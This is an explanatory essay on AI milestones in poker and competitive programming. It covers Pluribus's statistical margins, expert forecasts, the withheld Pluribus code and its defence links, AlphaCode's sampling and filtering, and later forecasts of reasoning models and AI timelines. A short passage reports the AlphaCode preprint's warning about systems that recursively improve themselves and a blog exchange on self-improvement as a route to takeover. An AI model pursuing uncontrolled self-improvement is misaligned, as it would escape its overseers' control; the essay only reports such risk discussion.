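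| Opponents | Hands | Pluribus's margin (thousandths of a big blind per hand) | Standard error | One-tailed p | Two-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five professionals at a time | 10,000 | 48 | 25 | 0.027 | 0.055 |
| Darren Elias | 5,000 | 40 | 22 | 0.035 | 0.069 |
| Chris Ferguson | 5,000 | 25 | 20 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Linus Loeliger | 5,000 | 5 | 10 | 0.31 | 0.62 |

In the main test, Pluribus's margin is 48/25 = 1.92 standard errors above zero. If Pluribus were only breaking even, luck would produce a result at least this good about 2.7% of the time. Brown and Sandholm report 0.028 for this one-tailed test and call the result significant at the usual 5% level. Luck would produce a result this far from zero in either direction about 5.5% of the time, which just misses that level. A one-tailed test is defensible, since the question was whether Pluribus could make a profit, but the result's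 significance depends on that choice.

In the second experiment, Pluribus beat Elias and Ferguson together by 32, with a standard error of 15. Combining this result with the main test's, treating the two as independent, gives a two-tailed p of about 0.004, so luck is an unlikely explanation for Pluribus's overall success.

It is less clear whether Pluribus was better than every professional. Two strong players at a six-player table can both profit from weaker ones, and Brown and Sandholm could not reliably measure the individual humans' win rates. Four of the thirteen professionals were two-player specialists who had already lost to Libratus. Loeliger, whom many considered the best six-player cash-game player in the world, finished his hands after the final version of the paper had gone to *Science*. By Facebook AI's figures, he came out almost level. Pluribus was probably better than a typical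 elite professional and about as good as the best.

### What the experts had expected

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers that covered 32 milestones, including poker. Thirty-seven respondents estimated when AI would be able to "play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker". Their median estimate was 3.6 years, or about the start of 2020, and Pluribus appeared in July 2019.

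Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, combined the same survey's answers by a different method and got a 50% chance of reaching the milestone by mid-2021. They counted Pluribus as meeting it about two years before that date. The experts look either accurate or slightly too cautious, depending on how their answers are combined. The experts had also estimated when a leading laboratory would be able to reach the milestone within a year if it tried, which must have been possible some time before July 2019.

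Sandholm was more surprised. "I never would have imagined we would reach this in my lifetime," he said of six-player poker in Scientific American's *Humans Fold*. The survey respondents came closer to predicting it than he did, although most of them did not work on poker and he is one of the field's leading specialists.

Whether Pluribus met the milestone is debatable. The World Series main event is a tournament. Players who lose their chips are out, the blinds rise, and prizes depend on finishing position, so a chip's monetary value changes as the event goes on. Pluribus played a cash game in which everyone started every hand with 10,000 chips, or 100 big blinds, and nobody tested it with the very short or very large stacks that a tournament produces. But any tournament win takes a great deal of luck, and amateurs have won the main event. Pluribus also competed well against two former champions,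 Ferguson and Greg Merson. It seems to have had the required skill but had not shown it in a tournament.

Whether poker counts as met affects the survey's overall record. By Zhang and colleagues' method, the 2016 respondents expected 3.92 milestones to be met by January 2022, with a 95% interval of 1 to 7. Two were met, poker and a DeepMind program's victory over the human benchmark on Atari games, which respondents had not expected until 2033. Without poker, the count falls to one, the bottom of the interval. Some other milestones may have been achievable but untried, so the low count is weak evidence that the experts were too optimistic.

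Respondents to the same surveys also forecast when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, which the 2016 survey defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2058 in the 2016 survey and by 2060 in the autumn 2019 survey, although *Science* had published the Libratus, AlphaZero, Capture the Flag and Pluribus papers in between. The 2019 survey used an easier definition, which required machines to do only 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker, so its date should have been earlier. Among the 49 people who answered the original question both times, the date moved from 2062 to 2076, though this could be chance in such a small group.

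One explanation is that the researchers had already expected results like these. A milestone that arrives roughly on time gives little reason to change a longer-term forecast. They also seem not to have connected the questions about milestones with those about HLMI, since in 2019 those who expected the milestones sooner did not expect HLMI any sooner.

AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2022 and again got a date of about 2060. In its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the date was 2047. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, so the 13-year shift was probably due much more to language models than to any game.

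### The withheld code

Brown and Sandholm released neither program. In both papers, they explain that people play poker commercially, so the risk of releasing the code "outweighs the benefits". The supplements contain pseudocode for the main components instead. Scientific American reported the team's concern that the code would help superhuman programs spread through online poker, where players cannot see whom they are playing.

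Pluribus's efficiency made that danger realistic. *Let's Read*, a walkthrough of the paper posted on a forum in 2019, estimated that the hardware needed to run Pluribus cost under $2,000. But the low cost also weakens the case for secrecy, because a capable programmer could try to rebuild Pluribus from the pseudocode without a large budget. Cheats also had other software. QuintAce, a company that sells poker software, points to a large Russian bot operation that Bloomberg exposed in 2024. Withholding the code may have slowed some people, but it did not keep bots out of online poker.

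It also meant that nobody outside the team could run Pluribus for another 100,000 hands to settle the doubt about its margin. By contrast, volunteers had checked AlphaZero's method by building and testing Leela.

The researchers also had a commercial interest in secrecy, which they disclosed. Sandholm had founded two companies, Strategic Machine and Strategy Robot, in which he and Brown held stakes. The companies had exclusive licences to earlier code from his laboratory, and that code made up most of Pluribus. Strategic Machine works on business, gaming and medicine, and Strategy Robot works on defence and intelligence. A Wired article excerpted in Slashdot's *A Poker-Playing Robot Goes To Work for the Pentagon* reported that Strategy Robot had a two-year US Army contract worth up to $10 million.

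The Army Research Office also helped fund the university's research. One of its managers told Quartz that such work could help model dogfights or guide policy in a geopolitical crisis. Facebook, which paid the professional players, said the code it had helped write would not go into defence applications, and Sandholm added that this code was useless for anything except poker. The promise therefore restricted very little, since it did not cover the older code or the general methods, which Strategy Robot was free to use. Sandholm sees defence work as a source of good research problems, and the Alfred Kordelin Foundation's *Professor Tuomas Sandholm Develops AI That Saves Lives* describes Strategy Robot's purpose as giving democratic nations the best tools for defence strategy. Still, the programs were withheld from other researchers on the grounds of public risk while a private company took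 the technology to the military.

### From poker to language models

In 2015, an earlier program by Brown and Sandholm lost to professionals. Brown noticed that it acted almost instantly, while the humans stopped to think about hard decisions. In a 2024 TED talk, he said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds improved its play as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer.

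The Libratus paper supports the direction of this claim, but not the exact figure. Brown and Sandholm tested Libratus against Baby Tartanian8, the program that had won them the 2016 computer poker championship. Using only its blueprint, Libratus lost by 8 thousandths of a big blind per hand (margin of error 15), so the two were about even. With detailed solving during play, it won by 63 thousandths (margin of error 28). Nearly all of its advantage over the earlier program came from this computation during play.

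In a July 2024 post quoted by QuintAce, Brown called Pluribus a "cautionary tale on overoptimizing for benchmarks" that was relevant to language models. He said the annual computer poker competition limited how much computing a program could use during play, so researchers concentrated on better blueprints and neglected search. This would help explain why a system that cost $144 to train did not appear years earlier.

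Brown joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on o1, a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI released a preview in September 2024 and reported that accuracy rose steadily as the model reasoned for longer. On a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o. Other laboratories soon built their own reasoning models, and such models achieved the gold-medal olympiad scores of July 2025.

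These results match Brown's main prediction, but the comparison with poker is loose. Pluribus searches with exact rules and known payoffs. A reasoning model has neither for most questions, and OpenAI had to train o1 with reinforcement learning to use the extra time well. Part of its improvement therefore came from training, and the gains have been clearest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer during training.

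Brown's argument also shows that forecasts based on training compute are incomplete, because they leave out the computation a system does while in use. Epoch AI's very low figure for Pluribus excludes the search it ran during play, after the first round of betting. A chart of training compute likewise excludes the computation that reasoning models do for each answer.

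## AlphaCode: programs for coding contests

AlphaCode, which DeepMind announced in February 2022, also did much of its computation while answering. It wrote up to a million candidate programs for each contest problem and submitted at most ten.

In a programming contest, entrants typically have about three hours to solve five to ten problems. Each problem describes a task in several paragraphs and gives one or more example inputs with the correct outputs. Entrants send their programs to a server, which runs them on hidden tests and accepts only those that pass every test within a time limit.

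In one problem of medium difficulty, a program must determine whether someone typing a string of letters, s, could end up with another string, t, by pressing Backspace instead of some of the letters. AlphaCode's solution compares the strings from the end, an approach the problem statement does not suggest. If the last letters match, it moves on to the next pair. If they differ, it skips two letters of s, because pressing Backspace in place of one letter also deletes the letter before it. Mike Mirzayanov, who founded the contest site Codeforces, said in DeepMind's *Competitive programming with AlphaCode* (2022) that he had been sceptical because even simple problems require entrants to invent an algorithm.

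### From a description to ten programs

AlphaCode is a language model, a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) describe training it on 715 gigabytes of public code in twelve programming languages, taken from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. They then trained it on 13,328 contest problems with human solutions, each labelled as correct or incorrect, and during contests they always prompted it for a correct one. The largest version has 41 billion parameters, or adjustable weights.

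Given a new problem, the model writes half its candidate programs in Python and half in C++. To make them more varied, the prompt also includes a random difficulty rating and random hints such as "greedy" or "brute force". The system runs every candidate on the example inputs and discards those that give wrong outputs, which removes about 99% of them. On roughly a tenth of problems no program passes, but on others thousands do.

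To choose among the remaining programs, a second model writes new test inputs. The correct outputs for these inputs are unknown, but programs that give the same outputs probably do the same thing, so the system groups those programs together. It submits one program from each group, starting with the largest group. A larger group is more likely to be right because correct programs behave alike, while wrong ones can fail in many ways.

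### What a million attempts bought

The table gives the share of problems that the 41-billion-parameter model solved with ten submissions. Li and colleagues used the validation problems to tune the system and kept the test problems for the end.

| Candidates per problem | Validation problems solved | Test problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 21.0% | 16.4% |
| 10,000 | 26.2% | 25.4% |
| 100,000 | 31.8% | 29.6% |
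| 1,000,000 | 34.2% | not reported |

The success rate rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so each further gain of a few percentage points takes ten times as much computation. On the validation problems, a tenfold increase in candidates added 4.4 points on average. At that rate, solving 90% would take about 5 × 10¹⁸ candidates per problem. Even that estimate is optimistic, because the last step in the table added only 2.4 points.

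Program length looked like an even harder limit. In *A short comment on AlphaCode*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2022) compared the method to very well-trained monkeys typing *Hamlet*. He reasoned that if a 20-line program takes a million attempts, a 200-line program might take 10⁶⁰, but added that nobody could be sure without testing it.

Davis's estimate amounts to assuming that every line has the same independent chance q of being right. If a 20-line program has a 10⁻⁶ chance of being right, q is about 0.5, and a 200-line program has a 10⁻⁶⁰ chance. But the result is very sensitive to q. If q rises to 0.99, a 200-line program is right about 13% of the time, so getting a correct one takes seven or eight attempts on average. The calculation shows that AlphaCode could not produce long programs by sampling alone, but it is little help in predicting what a better model could do.

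Li and colleagues had already seen that larger models gained more from each tenfold increase in candidates. Without the grouping step, their 9-billion-parameter model solved 30.1% of the validation problems with a million candidates. The 41-billion-parameter model would have needed only about a third as many to match it. A forecaster who extended one model's sampling curve would therefore have missed the main way such systems improve.

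### One performance, several numbers

For the main evaluation, DeepMind chose ten Codeforces contests from December 2021, each with more than 5,000 entrants, and simulated taking part in them after they had finished. AlphaCode's average rank was in the top 54.3% of entrants. Its estimated rating on Codeforces' Elo-like scale was 1238, which put it in the top 28% of users who had entered a contest in the previous six months.

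The two percentages describe the same results against different groups of people. Li and colleagues suggest that stronger players compete more often, so they make up a larger share of the entrants in any one contest than of all recent users. If that is the whole explanation, people rated above AlphaCode must enter about three times as often as those rated below it. Of every 100 users, the 28 rated above it would then submit 84 entries for every 72 from the other users, or about 54% of the contest field.

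AlphaCode solved about 34% of the problems, which is also consistent with a middling rank. Most of the problems it solved were easier ones, and solving a few of those is enough to place near the middle. According to Gizmodo, the *Science* paper compares this level to a "novice programmer" with a few months to a year of training. A novice can be a median contestant and also rank in the top 28% of recent users.

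The contest rank is the most reliable of these figures because Codeforces used its own full tests. The researchers examined 50 of a smaller model's programs that had passed the tests in DeepMind's problem set. They found that 4% were wrong and another 42% were too slow for the time limit, so 34% probably overstates the share of problems AlphaCode would have solved under contest rules.

AlphaCode's rank depended on hardware, because contests penalise late answers and more chips produce candidate programs faster. With no time penalty, AlphaCode would have averaged the top 48.4%, and with the maximum penalty, the top 77.2%. The estimate of 54.3% assumes a penalty between these two. Results also varied between contests, from the top 20.9% to the top 73.9%.

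### Copying and code quality

A model trained on so much public code might have memorised its answers. DeepMind guarded against this mainly by training only on data from before 15 July 2021 and evaluating on problems from after that date. The researchers also looked for the longest stretches of text that AlphaCode's correct programs shared with the training data. These were about as long as those for human solutions and mostly contained routine code for reading the input. The researchers examined 50 programs more closely and found no copied core logic.

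On one set of problems, 17.1% of a smaller model's programs were correct. When the researchers rewrote the problem descriptions to ask for the opposite, only 0.1% were. This was further evidence that the model was not simply recognising a familiar type of problem and reproducing a stock answer.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI* (Lertbanjongngam, Chinthanet and colleagues, 2022), an independent study, compared 44 AlphaCode programs from DeepMind's website with 31,736 human submissions to the same 22 problems. Four of AlphaCode's programs were identical to a human one, all on problems with the lowest difficulty rating. This is weak evidence of copying, because the problems appeared after AlphaCode's training data ended and short solutions to easy problems often look alike.

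The study found a more serious problem with the speed of AlphaCode's programs. On the largest inputs the problems allowed, eight of the 22 C++ programs and five of the 22 Python programs failed to finish within five seconds. The most similar human C++ programs all finished in under 1.5 seconds. Lertbanjongngam and colleagues partly blamed unnecessary nested loops. The sample is small, but the result agrees with DeepMind's own finding that many accepted programs were too slow.

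### The commentary in *Science* and the warning about risk

*Science* put AlphaCode on its cover in December 2022, ten months after the announcement. J. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote the accompanying commentary. GeekWire reports that Kolter was most surprised that AlphaCode had no built-in knowledge of how code is structured and had learned this from examples. He thought hybrid methods that add engineered knowledge might do better, and invited their supporters to try. SciTechDaily quotes his view that AlphaCode performs remarkably well "regardless of the degree to which it 'truly' understands the task".

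Davis had pointed out that people wrote the code that filters and selects candidates. Both descriptions are accurate, since Kolter was writing about the model and Davis about the whole system. Without this filtering, drawing more candidates barely improved the results, because ten random picks from a million are no better than ten from a thousand.

The preprint's section on broader impact covers insecure code, malware and jobs, and includes a two-sentence warning about long-term danger: coding ability could lead to systems that "recursively write and improve themselves", and so to rapid advances. The journal version probably keeps this warning, in the article or its supplement. Matthew Hutson's news story for *Science*, reposted by Portside as *AI Learns To Write Computer Code in 'Stunning' Advance*, lists self-improving software among the risks noted in the study.

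Self-improvement is central to the takeoff dispute, but AlphaCode was far from capable of it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *AlphaCode as a dog speaking mediocre English*, called the result "absolutely astounding" and wrote that it was not obvious how one gets from contest problems to conquering the human race. A reader, Søren Elverlin, replied that the standard route is self-improvement. He added that if he were hiring someone to improve AlphaCode, he would consider the skills it had shown relevant, though not central.

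### What forecasters made of a median rank

Machine programming had advanced faster than forecasters expected even before AlphaCode appeared. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 170 people answered the question *When will programs write programs for us?* (2016). Their median date was November 2026, and the middle half of the forecast ran from March 2023 to July 2032. Metaculus gives the actual date as 7 July 2021, when OpenAI researchers posted their paper on Codex, a model that writes short programs from descriptions.

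After February 2022, AlphaCode became a reference point for new prediction markets. *Will an AI win a gold medal on the IOI*, about the International Olympiad in Informatics, cites it as background. Another market was on when one model would solve 90% of DeepMind's own problem set within the ten-submission limit. It had only nine traders, who gave most weight to 2025.

Much of the argument was about whether the result applied to ordinary software work. Davis objected to a headline that called AlphaCode as good as an average human programmer, which DeepMind had not claimed. Codeforces users are a self-selected group, and contests test a narrow skill. The programmer James Shore wrote in *AlphaCode and the Future of Programming* that the core of the job is to work out what people want and express it clearly, in a way that is easy to change later. Armando Solar-Lezama of MIT told Hutson that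 real projects involve large bodies of code spread over many places. Hendler (2023) stressed in *Understanding the limits of AI coding*, a letter to *Science*, that such systems were far from useful for applications with millions of lines of code.

These were fair descriptions of AlphaCode, whose programs could be no longer than 768 tokens, or fragments of text, but they were a poor guide to how long the limits would last. In June 2023 a Metaculus user, LordNPython, asked when a freely available AI could write working programs of at least 50,000 lines, and the median answer from 38 forecasters was July 2026. Metaculus annulled the question a year later, so it has no official outcome. But in July 2026 *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, by the programmer Jarred Sumner, described how Anthropic's Claude had translated about 535,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in 11 days, with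 one engineer supervising.

### From the median to a perfect score

In December 2023 Google DeepMind released AlphaCode 2, which used its Gemini Pro language model. It solved 43% of 77 problems from 12 newer contests with ten submissions per problem, while the original AlphaCode solved 25%. DeepMind estimated that AlphaCode 2 did better than 85% of entrants. It needed only about 100 candidate programs to match what the original had done with a million, a ten-thousandfold reduction in under two years. Extrapolating the 2022 sampling curve would not have predicted this reduction.

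OpenAI's reasoning models then made most of AlphaCode's selection procedure unnecessary. The company's paper *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports Codeforces ratings of 1673 for o1 and 2724 for its successor o3. Only about one competitor in 500 has a higher rating than o3. A version of o1 prepared for the 2024 informatics olympiad generated 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem and grouped them much as AlphaCode had. o3 scored higher on the same problems without this hand-designed procedure, having learned to write a slow but simple solution and check its faster program against it.

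Forecasters did not always expect progress this fast. In *Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024?*, RyanBeck (2024) asked 489 people, who put the chance at 1%, and no AI won that year. In August 2025, OpenAI reported a gold-medal score at the informatics olympiad. A month later, at the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems within the five-hour limit. The best student team solved 11, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10. Yujia Li had told GeekWire in 2022 of a "massive gap" between AlphaCode and top programmers, which AI systems closed in less than three years.

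A Metaculus question from June 2021 produced a later forecast. It asked when an AI would solve more than 80% of contest-level problems at the first attempt, and the median answer from 140 forecasters was April 2027. Requiring success at the first attempt is stricter than contest rules, and the question also depends on someone running the right test and reporting the result. Researchers tend to stop using old benchmarks once models do well on them, so a late forecast may partly reflect doubt that anyone will run the test.

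### Does it matter that a machine can check the answer?

Sceptics can accept all these results and still argue that contests are special because their results are quick and exact to check. The rules of chess determine who has won, and in a programming contest a server tests whether a program passes. A system can therefore train on millions of results or discard its own bad answers, but most work can't be checked this way. Quanta Magazine made this point about games after AlphaZero, and Davis applied it to AlphaCode, estimating that its success rate would fall by a factor of about 100 if it had no example inputs and outputs, which people could usually manage without.

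Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a current version of the argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect rapid progress to continue and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. But they see a "growing chasm" between performance on tasks with verifiable answers and performance on open-ended tasks, and they expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on capability.

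Sumner's translation project fits their distinction, because the old program shows what the new one should do. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE [software engineering] tasks* explains why size matters less in such cases. An AI agent can write tests, fix whatever fails and repeat, so it can usually recover from a bad early decision. Several agents can also write tests independently. This weakens Davis's extrapolation, which assumed that every line had to be right on the first attempt.

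The boundary between checkable and open-ended work is also less fixed than the argument suggests. AlphaCode's second model could generate test inputs but not the correct outputs. o3 produced outputs to compare a program's results with, and newer agents write whole test suites. As models get better at writing tests, more work becomes checkable, although a test suite cannot show whether the customer asked for the right program.

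The most direct evidence against a growing gap comes from the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and video, and people judge whether a client would accept the work as at least as good as a professional's. At launch, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, about twice the figure for its Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

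AI is therefore improving quickly at open-ended work, though it still fails on most of these projects. It is harder to say whether the gap between open-ended and checkable work is growing. Contest scores cannot rise above 100%, so the gap appears to shrink when they are used for comparison, even though AI has moved on to much harder checkable tasks, such as open problems in mathematics. The index also leaves out work that depends on dealing with a client or a team, where Shore and Kapoor's group would expect the most difficulty, and it does not test their claim about organisations.

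### What forecasters watch in 2026

Forecasters now rely less on whether AI has beaten people at a particular task. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index, which can keep rising after models have solved any one of them. In November 2026, Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous best. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a software task can take a person before AI agents fail at it half the time. Both measures still depend heavily on tasks that a computer can grade.

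The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, relies mainly on an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one leading laboratory. All the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest gave only even odds of its arriving before 2029.

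Research speed-up relates much more directly than contest rank to the danger of self-improving systems mentioned in AlphaCode's preprint, but it is also much harder to check. DeepMind submitted AlphaCode's programs through three public Codeforces accounts, where anyone could look them up. But to estimate a research speed-up, forecasters have to judge how fast a laboratory would have advanced without AI, and most of the information they need is private.
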